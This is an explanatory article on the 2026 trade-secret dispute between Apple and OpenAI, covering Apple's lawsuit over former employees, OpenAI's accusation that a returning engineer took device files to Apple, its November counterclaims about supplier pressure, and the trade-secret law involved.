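# OpenAI's 2026 claim that a former employee took device trade secrets to Apple

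## The accusation, the two companies and the law of trade secrets

On 14 October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, told a federal court in California that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased device and gone to work for Apple. The man had come to OpenAI from Apple and went back after six months. According to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), OpenAI said he had sent more than a hundred files to personal accounts and had presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple denies the accusation and said it had found no evidence for it. On 27 November OpenAI included the accusation in its counterclaims, which a defendant brings against the plaintiff within the same lawsuit. As of early December no court had ruled on them.

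Apple had sued OpenAI three months before OpenAI's filing, alleging similar thefts from Apple. OpenAI made its filing in that lawsuit, so one judge now has both companies' accusations before him.

### From partners to rivals

Two years earlier the companies had been partners. On 10 June 2024 they announced that Apple would build ChatGPT into the software of the iPhone, iPad and Mac. OpenAI (2024) said that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could pass a question to ChatGPT, along with any document or photo, if the user agreed, and then present the answer. ChatGPT would also help people write and make images inside Apple's Writing Tools. People could use the service without an OpenAI account, and OpenAI would not store their requests if they did. Apple's executives did not disclose the financial terms, but Fortune (2024) reported that Apple was not paying OpenAI. OpenAI did gain a route to Apple's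 customers. Taha (2026), in *Apple sues OpenAI over stealing 'trade secrets'*, noted that iPhone owners could buy a ChatGPT subscription from the phone's settings menu.

This partnership was already in trouble before Apple went to court. Axios' *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets* cites earlier press reports that OpenAI was preparing legal action over the partnership and had considered sending Apple a notice of breach of contract. Shultz (2026) wrote in *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets* that by the end of November 2026 Apple had mostly abandoned ChatGPT in favor of Google's Gemini. These disagreements are not part of the trade-secret case. Apple said in a footnote to its *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) that the ChatGPT agreement was "not at issue".

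The case concerns hardware. In 2023 Jony Ive, once Apple's chief design officer, began working with OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A year later Ive founded io Products with Tang Tan, Evans Hankey and Scott Cannon, who had also worked at Apple. Tan had run product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, and Hankey had succeeded Ive as head of industrial design. *A letter from Sam & Jony* (Altman and Ive, 2025) announced on 21 May 2025 that io would merge with OpenAI, and the merger took effect on 9 July. According to Apple's complaint, the price was about $6.5 billion.

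Ive and his design firm, LoveFrom, stayed independent of OpenAI while taking on "deep design and creative responsibilities" across the company. Axios describes him as the leader of its device work. Apple sued Tan, who became OpenAI's chief hardware officer, but not Ive.

OpenAI has never publicly specified its first device, so most of what outsiders know comes from Bloomberg reports based on unnamed sources. In July, Horne (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, summarized a report of a smart speaker with no screen, which the owner can move around the home and which may use cameras, sensors and personal data to offer help unprompted. OpenAI reportedly planned to show it in 2026 and sell it in 2027. In August, Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI's ring-shaped smart speaker will reportedly cost between $300 and $400*, relayed that price range, and in October Bloomberg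 again described a doughnut-shaped speaker costing more than $300.

These plans have changed before and may change again. In January 2026 an OpenAI executive told Axios that the device would arrive in the first half of the year, but it did not. People who spoke to Gurman (2026) for *OpenAI engineer's 'LOL' moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* said there was little to show beyond concepts and early prototypes when OpenAI bought io. OpenAI has also explored earbuds and smart glasses, and is working on a replacement for the smartphone. Apple is developing home devices, glasses and AirPods with cameras. The two companies also share manufacturers. Apple says in its complaint that OpenAI has engaged Foxconn, which assembles the iPhone, and the component makers Luxshare and Goertek, both established Apple suppliers. Either company would therefore be interested in a list of who makes which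 part and on what terms.

Nearly all of the reported moves between the two companies have been from Apple to OpenAI. Apple counted "over four hundred" of its former employees at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI gave a similar figure in its November counterclaims, saying that 400 people had left Apple for OpenAI so far, The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reported. Gurman wrote that most of the recruits came from Apple's hardware engineering division and that better pay was part of the attraction.

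OpenAI says the figure is why Apple wants to frighten other employees out of leaving. Apple treats it as the context for the thefts it alleges, though its own lawyer told the judge in October that OpenAI had only "a few bad apples" among the 400. By that account, the headcount is not evidence that any particular person took anything.

### Apple's lawsuit

Apple filed its complaint, *Apple Inc. v. Liu*, No. 5:26-cv-07078, on 10 July 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The case is before Judge Edward Davila in San Jose. Apple sued Tan; Chang Liu, an engineer who had left Apple for OpenAI that January; OpenAI's nonprofit foundation; its commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC; and io Products. It brought four claims under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), the 2016 federal law that lets trade-secret owners sue in federal court, and two for breach of contract, according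 to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*. The contracts are the confidentiality agreements that Apple employees sign when hired. Apple wants damages, the return of its material and court orders against any further use of it. It says it wrote to OpenAI with its concerns in February and got no reply. OpenAI and both men deny the allegations, and OpenAI told the court that it has "no need or desire for Apple's trade secrets."

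### What the law protects

The DTSA defines a trade secret broadly. The text in OpenJurist's *18 USC 1839* covers "all forms and types" of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, including designs, prototypes, methods and processes. Two conditions narrow the definition (govinfo, 2021). The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

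Apple devotes several pages of its complaint to the first condition. It describes confidentiality agreements, annual training, code names for projects, locked buildings, and file stores open only to people working on the relevant project. It also says that it shuts off access to its network storage when an employee leaves. Apple says a software bug caused that last measure to fail in Liu's case, but the statute requires only reasonable measures, not perfect ones.

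The second condition depends heavily on timing. A picture of a speaker may be valuable to a competitor a year before launch but worthless once the speaker is on sale. Details the press has already published, such as a doughnut shape, are hard to defend as secrets. Test results, production methods and supplier terms can stay valuable much longer because customers cannot see them by looking at the product. OpenAI says the files in its accusation included images of unreleased hardware, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information, so some would lose their value sooner than others.

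Misappropriation means wrongfully acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret. Acquiring one is wrongful if the person knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. Disclosing or using one without the owner's consent is wrongful if the person obtained it improperly, or knew or had reason to know that it came through someone who had obtained it improperly or had a duty to keep it secret. The words "reason to know" matter for companies because a manager does not avoid liability simply by not asking where a drawing came from.

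The lay summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1839* includes theft, bribery, lying, spying and breaking a duty of secrecy among improper means. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful. Apple could buy OpenAI's speaker once it is on sale, take it apart and learn what it can from the parts, but it could not lawfully get the same knowledge before then from someone it knew had promised OpenAI to keep it confidential.

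A trade secret owner who wins can get an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something, as well as damages or a reasonable royalty. If the conduct was willful and malicious, the court can add exemplary damages, which are extra money as punishment.

### Why employees may leave but secrets may not

California gives employees unusual freedom to join a competitor. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids nearly every contract that stops a person from practicing a lawful trade or profession, so employers there generally cannot enforce a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a rival. The rule is based on the idea that people own their skills. An engineer who has spent eight years designing circuit boards cannot unlearn that skill, and a law that kept her from using it elsewhere would tie her to one employer.

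An engineer with a duty to keep the drawings for next year's phone confidential may still take any job she likes, but she may not disclose the drawings to her new employer. The DTSA likewise does not let a judge forbid someone from taking a job. Any conditions the judge places on the new job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

Both companies accept this in principle. Apple wrote in its complaint that it was "not surprising" that some OpenAI staff knew Apple's confidential information, and that they were obliged to keep it to themselves. The companies disagree about which knowledge counts as skill and which as a trade secret. OpenAI accuses Apple of treating "ordinary job interviews" as theft, and so of using trade secret law to keep staff whom California allows to leave. The distinction is hardest to enforce when someone remembers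 a secret and passes it on in conversation, because talk leaves few traces. Emails and downloads leave logs, which helps explain why files are so prominent in both sides' accusations.

### Taking, receipt and use

An accusation that a recruit brought secrets to a new employer contains three claims that need separate proof: the employee took the information, the new employer received it, and the new employer used it.

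In an invented case, an engineer at a lamp company emails himself the drawing of an unreleased hinge the night before he resigns. His old employer may well have a claim against him for taking it, but if the drawing sits unopened in his private mailbox, his new employer has received nothing. If he shows it to his new boss, the new company has received the information, and that alone may count as wrongful acquisition if the boss knew or should have known where it came from. If the boss then changes the company's own hinge to match, the company has used the information. If she prefers her own design and changes nothing, the old employer will struggle to show use, and the harm is much harder to value in money.

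A trade secret may have been used even if the product hasn't changed. Apple claims as trade secrets both the methods that work and its "negative know-how", the record of approaches its engineers tried and rejected. If the drawing in the example shows that a certain hinge cracks after a thousand turns, and the boss drops her plan to try that hinge, she has saved months of work, but nobody could tell by comparing the finished lamps.

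The evidence for each claim is also in a different place. The old employer can usually investigate the taking by itself, using its own mail server and download logs. Evidence that the new employer received or used the secrets is mostly in that company's messages, meeting notes and design files. Apple concedes that it has "virtually no visibility" into what happened at OpenAI. OpenAI was in the same position in October, when it asked Davila for time to investigate whether Apple possessed or had used the files. Each side therefore depends on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which the parties must hand over documents and testimony. Two other disputes bear on how much a new employer must know or do before it shares the blame for a recruit's taking: a suit against OpenAI by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and one by the start-up iyO against a former executive.

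### Timeline

- 10 June 2024: Apple and OpenAI announce that ChatGPT will become part of Apple's software.
- 21 May 2025: OpenAI announces its purchase of io Products. The merger takes effect on 9 July.
- 10 July 2026: Apple sues OpenAI, io Products, Tang Tan and Chang Liu.
- Early August 2026: Apple seeks a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrain OpenAI until the case is decided, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026).
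- 13 October 2026: Davila orders OpenAI to hand over some documents on a faster schedule, according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.
- 14 October 2026: OpenAI makes its accusation about the returning employee. At a hearing hours later, Davila says that he is "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction.
- 27 November 2026: OpenAI files its counterclaims, and Apple denies them.
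- 19 July 2027: Trial date for Apple's case, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

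## OpenAI's October 2026 filing about the employee who returned to Apple

OpenAI made its accusation in a supplement to a case management statement, a document in which opposing lawyers describe a case and propose a timetable. The two companies had given Judge Davila the statement on 1 October 2026, and he was due to discuss it with them on 14 October. OpenAI filed the supplement that day, and Apple filed a reply the same day. The fullest press account of both filings is Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Employee Sent Over 100 Confidential Files* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* and Claims Journal date OpenAI's filing to Wednesday the 14th, but Reuters, whose story The Express Tribune ran as *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about unreleased device* (2026), dates it to Tuesday the 13th.

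A case management statement is an unsworn filing that helps a judge schedule a case, and it does not ask him to decide who is right. OpenAI's statement asked Davila to manage the case in a way that would let it investigate and, "if necessary, file and pursue counterclaims". OpenAI brought no claim against Apple or the former employee that day. Until it filed counterclaims on 27 November, Apple had no formal claim to answer, and OpenAI did not have to set out its facts in the detail that a counterclaim needs.

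The request was not late. Defendants normally file counterclaims with their answer to the complaint, and a defendant that has asked the judge to dismiss the case, as OpenAI had, generally doesn't have to answer until the judge rules on that request.

### How OpenAI says it found out

OpenAI did not name the man in the public copy of the filing. He spent six months at OpenAI, and his last day was 2 June 2026, 38 days before Apple sued. He must therefore have joined around the start of December 2025, about five months after the io merger took effect.

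According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told the court that it had learned of the employee's conduct through "a recent and ongoing forensic investigation arising from this lawsuit". In such an investigation, specialists copy a company's laptops and mail accounts and examine the logs of what left its network. Apple's suit is about what former Apple employees brought to OpenAI. Since he had worked at Apple before, investigators looking for Apple's files may well have found evidence of OpenAI files leaving the company.

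Apple says it first heard of the matter on 9 October, more than four months after the man's last day at OpenAI. Either OpenAI had not noticed the files leaving, or it had noticed and did not raise it with Apple. The delay could help Apple in court, though it would not excuse the man. Apple's lawyers could argue that OpenAI failed to take reasonable measures to protect its secrets, and ask what it had in place to prevent or detect an employee sending device images to a private account. OpenAI's lawyers could ask Apple similar questions about the software bug in Chang Liu's case.

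### The files

OpenAI was firmer in alleging that the man took files than in its other allegations. It said he had sent more than a hundred highly confidential files about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts. These allegedly included detailed pictures of the hardware, project files, and files on engineering, manufacturing, suppliers, cosmetic standards for the device's finishes, and how its components were to be coated and sealed.

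A cosmetic standard specifies how a finished surface must look, such as how much the color may vary or how long a scratch can be before factory inspectors reject the part. Coating and sealing reports typically cover ways to keep out moisture and dust, and how well each treatment held up in tests. Companies develop both through trial and error with their factories, so these files would probably keep their value longer than the images.

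The number of files is a poor measure of their value. Ten files may be versions of one drawing, and one page of supplier prices could matter more than ninety photographs.

OpenAI also listed kinds of documents without saying which facts in them were secret. It has criticized Apple for much the same thing. Egypt Independent's *OpenAI accuses former employee of leaking intel on AI device to Apple* (2026), a CNN story, reports OpenAI's argument that Apple has been unable to identify any stolen trade secrets. The omission means little at this stage, because a short supplement to a scheduling statement is not the place for an itemized list. It would matter much more at trial, where OpenAI would have to identify particular information and show that competitors did not already know it and that it belonged to OpenAI. Ownership could become harder to prove if Apple proved its own case, because OpenAI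 could not claim any manufacturing data derived from Apple's secrets as its own.

OpenAI said that the man sent some of the files just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June, his final day, when it was a little after nine in the morning on 1 June in California. Egypt Independent reports that he sent the last file on his final day, which is consistent with this. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026) states that he sent all of them that day, which OpenAI did not claim.

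The timing bears on his intentions. There are few innocent explanations for an employee sending himself a hundred files about an unreleased device in his last hours at a company. An employee who occasionally forwarded files to a private account over six months may have been careless or wanted to work from home, and may never have deleted them. That could still breach his duty of confidentiality, but it would look less like preparation for a new job. Press accounts of the filing do not give the dates on which he sent files before 2 June, or the number he sent that day.

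Logs of outgoing messages usually record the time, the recipient's address, and the name and size of any attachment. If OpenAI has such logs, it should be able to prove the transfers regardless of what Apple finds. The logs would not show whether the man later opened the files, deleted them or passed them on. OpenAI presumably gave him access to many of the files for his work, so its complaint would be that he broke a duty of secrecy by sending them out, not that he accessed them without permission.

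### The alleged presentation

OpenAI's evidence that Apple received anything is harder to assess. OpenAI told the court that it understands the man gave senior Apple leaders a presentation on OpenAI's product plans, that Apple's vice president of operations in Asia was among those who heard it, and that it "appears to have happened months ago". It did not hedge in either way when it described the files. In the press accounts, OpenAI gives no date for the meeting and no source for its belief, and it identifies only one attendee, by job title.

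The forensic investigation does not easily explain how OpenAI learned of this, because a search of OpenAI's own computers would not normally reveal a meeting inside Apple after the man had left. OpenAI presumably heard about it from someone, perhaps a person who attended or someone whose message reached an OpenAI employee. Testimony from an attendee would be strong evidence, while a third-hand rumor would justify little more than asking Apple some questions. The word "understands" could describe knowledge from either source.

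If the man spoke as an Apple employee, the meeting took place after 2 June, and if "months ago" means at least two months before 14 October, it took place by mid-August. The exact date could matter because, if he spoke before 10 July, Apple's leaders would have heard a recently departed OpenAI employee describe OpenAI's plans while Apple was preparing to sue OpenAI over information from former Apple employees.

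If it happened, the presentation would connect Apple to the man's conduct in a way that the files alone do not. The executives would have heard whatever he disclosed, and if they knew he had just come from a competitor, they would have had reason to wonder whether he was free to disclose it. He could have spoken from memory, so OpenAI's secrets could have reached Apple without leaving a document on its servers.

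Whether the man disclosed a secret depends on what he told Apple's executives, and OpenAI's phrase "product plans" is too broad to settle that. By mid-August the press had already reported the speaker's basic design and likely price, so repeating those would have disclosed nothing secret. He probably did disclose secrets if he told the executives which factory would make the speaker, what the factory would charge and which finishes had failed in testing.

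The accusation makes some sense given the vice president's job. Apple's operations staff deal with factories and suppliers, so an executive in that role would have more use for manufacturing data than for a picture of a speaker. Several categories of files on OpenAI's list would have interested such a person. That is a reason to investigate whether the man drew on the files for his talk, but it is not evidence that he did, and OpenAI does not directly claim so in the quoted parts of the filing.

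### HomeView and the question of use

After describing the presentation, OpenAI wrote that Apple, "armed with that information", was making a new push into AI-enabled products, and gave Apple's new smart home line as its example. The Express Tribune identifies the product as HomeView, which Apple had announced on 13 October, the day before the filing. CNN described it as Apple's largest move into smart home products for almost ten years and said it came with a reworked Siri. AppleInsider's *OpenAI cries foul, says Apple stole secrets from it in 2026* (2026) took OpenAI to be implying that the theft had "somehow influenced" HomeView. In the press accounts, OpenAI does not name a feature, component or design decision that Apple took from its plans.

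OpenAI's argument rests on a sequence of events in which the man briefs Apple's leaders and Apple then announces a product. The dates make this argument weak. Apple announced HomeView 133 days, or 19 weeks, after the man's last day at OpenAI, and the presentation must have come some time after he left. Hardware takes longer than that to develop, because engineers have to settle the design, have factories make the tools, run trial batches, fix problems and get the product through regulatory tests before mass production can begin. OpenAI itself reportedly had little more than early prototypes of its speaker in mid-2025 and planned to start selling it in 2027.

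Apple is therefore unlikely to have conceived HomeView because of anything the man told it. If the briefing had given Apple the idea, the company would have had to go from idea to announcement in less than five months. The press accounts of the filing do not say when Apple began work on the product, and an exact starting date would strengthen or weaken this conclusion.

The information could have influenced Apple in smaller ways. Apple could have changed the software, the price or the wording of its advertising within a few weeks. It could have moved the announcement forward if it learned that OpenAI was close to a launch, or taken more time if it learned that OpenAI was a long way off. It could also have dropped an approach that OpenAI had already tried without success. Apple calls this kind of benefit negative know-how in its own complaint. Each of these would count as use if the information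 was a trade secret. None would be visible in the finished product, and OpenAI did not point to any of them.

Two other facts weaken the connection with HomeView. Apple says OpenAI raised its concern on 9 October, four days before the announcement, so HomeView cannot have prompted the concern, and OpenAI seems to have added the example late. Bloomberg also reported, in the story carried by Claims Journal, that people inside OpenAI regard their speaker as different from anything Apple is about to release. If the products do differ, it is less likely that one copied the other's design, though a method of sealing a component could be useful in both.

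OpenAI had a stronger argument about Apple's future products. It told the court it was very concerned that its secrets were "now circulating inside Apple", where engineers "can shape Apple's upcoming products" with them. Under the DTSA, a judge can issue an injunction against threatened misappropriation as well as actual misappropriation, so OpenAI would not have to prove that HomeView contained anything of its own. It would have to show that Apple has the information, or is about to get it, and is likely to misuse it. The relevant products would then be those Apple was still designing in the summer of 2026.

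Apple's records could settle much of this, because engineers date their drawings, specifications and test plans. If HomeView's specification hardly changed after June, OpenAI's example fails. If a feature appeared a week after the presentation and closely matched something in OpenAI's files, Apple would have to explain where the idea came from. It would still have a good defense if its engineers had reached the idea on their own.

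### Apple's reply

In response to the filing, Apple told the court that OpenAI had contacted Apple at 2 p.m. on Friday 9 October to say it had reason to believe the employee had kept confidential information. Apple says it began to investigate that afternoon. It says it told OpenAI in writing on Monday 12 October that its search had not found any of OpenAI's confidential information, and asked for details that would let it search in other ways. According to Apple, OpenAI did not respond and instead filed its supplement two days later.

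Tech Times UK reports that Apple's lawyers said the personal phone numbers OpenAI had supplied did not match the number the man used for work at Apple. The lawyers also said that they had found no sign of OpenAI's files in the repositories associated with his work, and that nobody had told Apple about the alleged presentation.

If that is right, Apple spent the weekend looking for files because it had heard only about files. A search of one man's repositories might find a drawing he had copied onto Apple's network, but it would probably miss a talk he had given from memory or a slide deck he had shown from a private laptop. The places to look for a presentation are the attendees' calendars, notes and mailboxes, which Apple had no reason to search before it knew of the allegation. Its answer of 12 October is therefore some evidence about the files but very little about the presentation.

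The mismatch of phone numbers is harder to interpret. Many people have more than one number, and a man hiding files from his new employer would be unlikely to store them under his work number. The mismatch is consistent with Apple's position that anything he kept privately stayed outside its systems. It does not show whether he kept anything, because the records that would show this are at OpenAI and in his own accounts.

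Apple could also ask the man himself, since he works there. Bot Mutiny and Tech Times UK describe searches for files, but neither mentions an interview with him or the vice president. The court would learn more from sworn statements by both of them about whether the meeting took place and what he said there than from another search of his folders.

Apple issued a broader denial to the press, saying that it had found no evidence to support OpenAI's allegations and that it has policies and procedures to keep new employees from using a previous employer's confidential information. Such policies help a company show that it did not invite the conduct, but they do not show that a particular recruit obeyed them. OpenAI could say the same of its own rules when Apple accuses OpenAI's staff. Apple also told CNN that it would work with OpenAI to remediate any OpenAI information found on Apple's systems,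 which usually means isolating the material, finding out who has opened it and removing it.

Apple also told the court that the matter was unrelated to the present lawsuit, "which concerns OpenAI's misuse of Apple's confidential information", and told reporters that OpenAI was trying to distract from the evidence against its own employees. The first objection is weaker than it seems, because the federal rules let a defendant bring a counterclaim unrelated to the plaintiff's claim, though the judge may then hold separate trials. The second concerns OpenAI's motive, which doesn't affect whether the man sent the files. A wish to distract would explain the timing, since OpenAI filed hours before a hearing on Apple's request for an injunction and the accusation gave reporters a second story that day. But scheduling would also explain it, because the judge was going to discuss the timetable at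 the same hearing, and a party that wants time for a possible counterclaim has to ask before he sets the dates.

### Assurances and specifics

OpenAI complained to the court that it had raised the issue with Apple directly and had received no assurance that Apple wasn't holding or using the material. Apple complained that OpenAI had filed without notice. Both complaints can be accurate on the dates Apple gives. OpenAI warned Apple about the employee on 9 October but, by Apple's account, did not mention that it was going to file. Apple replied on 12 October that it had been unable to find the material, which is not an assurance that it didn't have it.

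A promise of that kind would have been rash after one weekend, because a company as large as Apple could not honestly vouch for every laptop and mailbox by Monday. OpenAI allowed only five days between its first warning and its filing, whereas Apple says it wrote to OpenAI about its own concerns in February and went to court in July. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which was adding a few paragraphs to an existing case, while Apple was starting one. Still, OpenAI could have both answered the letter of 12 October and filed its supplement.

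Apple's request for specifics was reasonable, because no one can search a large network for "confidential information" without file names, project code names, distinctive phrases or the addresses of the accounts involved. OpenAI had reason to be careful about sharing these, since a competitor could learn from file names alone which parts a device contains and who makes them.

The two sides could get around this problem by agreeing that only their outside law firms will see the list. On 14 October they accepted that restriction for some of the documents OpenAI had to hand over in Apple's case. OpenAI could also supply hashes, which are short strings of characters that a program calculates from the contents of each file. For practical purposes, two different files never have the same hash. Apple could compare OpenAI's hashes with those of the files on its own systems without learning what OpenAI's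 files contain. This would catch a drawing that the man had saved under another name, because renaming a file does not change its hash. It would miss a screenshot of the drawing, an edited version or anything he had retyped into a slide, because those files would have different hashes.

Apple told the court that it would continue to work with OpenAI to investigate. Six weeks later, when OpenAI filed its counterclaims, 9to5Mac summarized Apple's October answer. *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the passage, which repeats that Apple had not found any of OpenAI's information and had asked for more detail. The passage mentions no result from any later search.

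## The November 2026 counterclaims against Apple

On 27 November 2026, OpenAI filed counterclaims in Apple's lawsuit, turning its October accusation into a legal claim that Apple has to answer. The same day, it withdrew its motion to dismiss Apple's case. *OpenAI countersues Apple over alleged trade secret theft*, an AFP story in Gulf News, reports that OpenAI gave no reason for the withdrawal. OpenAI probably no longer needed the motion, which had let it delay answering Apple's complaint. It can still argue later that Apple's claims fail as a matter of law.

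In November OpenAI broadened its accusation, which in October had concerned only the employee who returned to Apple. Its lawyers wrote that Apple was trying "to compete unfairly by any means available". They alleged that Apple had obtained OpenAI's secrets through the man it rehired, pressed suppliers not to work with OpenAI, and used its employment terms to keep engineers from leaving. They said Apple's motive was that OpenAI's planned devices threaten to "outcompete Apple on what Apple views as its own turf."

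### The claims and the laws behind them

Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud*, reports that the filing is 81 pages long and contains twelve counterclaims. The Reuters and AFP stories give neither figure. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets*, lists three legal grounds: theft of trade secrets under federal law, interference with contracts, and unfair competition under California law. OpenAI may have brought several counterclaims under one statute, as Apple did with its four DTSA claims, and there may also be grounds that Faisal left out.

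The grounds lead to different remedies. The DTSA allows both injunctions and money. A company that proves interference with its contracts can recover the resulting losses. Under California's unfair competition law, a private party can get an injunction and the return of money or property that the defendant took from it, but no damages. OpenAI would therefore need the interference claim, or something like it, to recover the higher production costs it blames on Apple.

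Inquisitr reported on 27 November that the damages and remedies OpenAI wanted were not yet known. Judging from its allegations, OpenAI may seek orders that keep its files away from Apple's hardware teams and forbid Apple to threaten suppliers.

OpenAI also has a legal reason to plead more than the theft. California's trade secret statute generally displaces other state-law claims that rest on the same taking of information. An unfair competition claim based only on the employee's files would therefore probably fail, so the allegations about suppliers and employment terms give that claim a separate basis.

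The employee does not appear to be a defendant. Press accounts describe the counterclaims as directed at Apple and still do not name him. Apple, by contrast, sued Tang Tan and Chang Liu personally. The federal rules would have let OpenAI bring the employee into the case along with Apple. If he stays out of it, OpenAI can still subpoena him for testimony and the contents of his accounts, but an order against Apple would not by itself make him pay anything. OpenAI would also have to prove either that Apple itself acted wrongfully or that Apple is legally responsible for what he did.

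### What the employee knew, and why he joined

According to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, the man had access during his six months at OpenAI to specific information about a new device and to the company's roadmap for later hardware, which sets out what it intends to build, in what order and roughly when. Pictures of the speaker will lose their value once it goes on sale, but the roadmap could stay secret for years. It is also easier to remember than a drawing or a test report.

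Having access to the roadmap does not prove that he disclosed it, and the news accounts do not say that it was among the files he sent out. If it was not, OpenAI would have to show that he disclosed it some other way, most obviously in the presentation he allegedly gave to senior Apple staff.

OpenAI was more specific about that presentation than it had been in October. According to Gulf News, the counterclaims allege that he gave it in July "at Apple's request." If Apple asked him to brief its senior staff on the plans of the competitor he had just left, it could hardly say later that it had no reason to wonder where his information came from. But a manager might instead have asked him to talk about the market for smart speakers, or about his earlier work at Apple, so the wording of the request would be important evidence. The July date also leaves open whether he gave the presentation before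 or after Apple sued on the 10th. The news accounts do not explain how OpenAI learned of the date or the request.

The accounts differ on the number of files. Gulf News refers to "dozens of OpenAI documents" about a prototype, which the man allegedly sent to his personal phone numbers. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI countersues Apple, accusing it of pressuring suppliers* that the filing repeats the October figure of more than a hundred. Both could be right if dozens of the files were about the prototype and the total was more than a hundred. The phone numbers suggest that he used a messaging app for at least some of the transfers, which would explain why OpenAI gave Apple phone numbers to check in October.

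Apple denied using the rehired employee to obtain OpenAI's confidential information. The denial goes further than Apple's October statement that it had found no evidence, because it covers what Apple did as well as what its search found. It would still be true if the employee had kept files at home and never shown them to anyone at Apple.

OpenAI's most serious new allegation about the man himself was its suggestion to the court that, "given the timing", stealing the documents "may have been his reason for joining OpenAI in the first place." The sequence fits a planned theft. He came from Apple, stayed half a year, sent files to himself on his last day, returned to Apple and allegedly briefed its senior staff within two months.

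It fits a less dramatic story almost as well. An engineer joins OpenAI in good faith, dislikes it, arranges to return to Apple and, in his last days, takes whatever might make him useful there. That would still be wrongful, but he would have formed the plan in May rather than the previous autumn. About 400 people have moved from Apple to OpenAI, and a few of them would probably return within months for ordinary reasons.

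His conduct in his first weeks at OpenAI would be better evidence of his motive than his conduct at the end. OpenAI's inference would be much stronger if he was already sending himself files or opening folders that his work did not require. If nearly all the transfers came in his final days, a late decision would be the better explanation. An understanding before he left Apple that he would return by summer, or regular messages to his former manager about OpenAI's designs, would also strengthen the inference. Applications to other companies in the spring, a quarrel with a supervisor or a family reason for moving would weaken it.

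The man's finances could also indicate whether he meant to stay at OpenAI. Employees at large technology companies usually receive part of their pay in shares that they forfeit if they leave too early. If he gave up a large sum to join OpenAI and had to negotiate his return to Apple from scratch, he probably meant to stay. That would be less likely if Apple had protected his shares or held his job open.

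OpenAI can win its trade secret claim without proving any of this. Under the DTSA, the test is whether someone wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used a secret, regardless of why he took the job. Evidence of advance planning would help OpenAI argue that his conduct was willful and malicious, which exemplary damages require. To get those damages from Apple, OpenAI would also need evidence of Apple's own state of mind or a legal basis for attributing the man's state of mind to Apple. The sentence OpenAI wrote concerns only his reason for joining. In the press accounts, OpenAI does not allege that Apple sent him, and it presumably would have led with that allegation if it had good evidence.

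### Pressure on suppliers

Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI accuse Apple de freiner ses projets de terminaux IA* (2026) notes that OpenAI has mastered developing large language models but still has to build a network of partners that can design, assemble and produce devices in large numbers. Many of the firms with that experience gained it by working for Apple. A supplier that has to choose between an established customer and one that has yet to sell a device will usually keep the established one, so Apple would not have to say much to influence the decision.

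The counterclaims accuse Apple of "unlawfully pressuring vendors not to work with OpenAI". Apple allegedly requires suppliers to tell it which projects they have for OpenAI and who is working on them. Constantin, relaying Bloomberg's report, adds that Apple asks specifically about its former employees and then tries to keep anyone who has worked on an OpenAI product off Apple jobs. This makes suppliers reluctant to assign engineers to OpenAI, because they may be unable to use those engineers for Apple, their larger customer.

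As evidence, OpenAI says that some suppliers told it they were afraid of losing Apple's business, and that some moved or rescheduled meetings so that Apple would not see them. It says one supplier put OpenAI's production on the night shift and another dropped planned work "because of threats from Apple." The passages quoted in the press do not name any of these suppliers.

How strongly the night shift supports a claim of coercion depends on the supplier's reasons for it. Le Monde Informatique, citing AFP, writes that the supplier wanted to avoid attracting Apple's attention. According to Constantin, the supplier wanted to keep OpenAI's work from overlapping with Apple's, and the change raised OpenAI's costs. If the supplier was hiding OpenAI's work from Apple, it was probably afraid, which would support a claim of coercion. But it may simply have been keeping each customer's designs out of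 the other's sight, which both would normally want. That would do little to support the claim, even though the extra cost to OpenAI would be the same.

Apple has a legitimate interest in keeping some separation between its work and OpenAI's at shared suppliers. In its own case, it alleges that OpenAI had a shared supplier copy one of Apple's metal-finishing methods. Writing about Apple's complaint, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that a company entering a neighboring market takes on trade secret risks if it recruits from an established competitor and uses overlapping suppliers without strict controls. Asking a supplier which of its employees work on both accounts is a natural first step toward such controls. The alleged rule about staff also has an innocent use, since an engineer who goes straight from OpenAI's speaker to an Apple product might bring OpenAI's secrets along, and Apple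 would then face the kind of accusation it faces now.

The details of the rule would show whether it was really meant to protect secrets. A restriction that covers engineers on similar components for a limited period looks like a precaution. A permanent ban from all Apple work for anyone who has worked on an OpenAI product protects few additional secrets and makes OpenAI a much less attractive customer. If Apple doesn't apply the same rule to people who work for Samsung or Google, it would need a reason for singling out OpenAI, and would probably cite the thefts it alleges.

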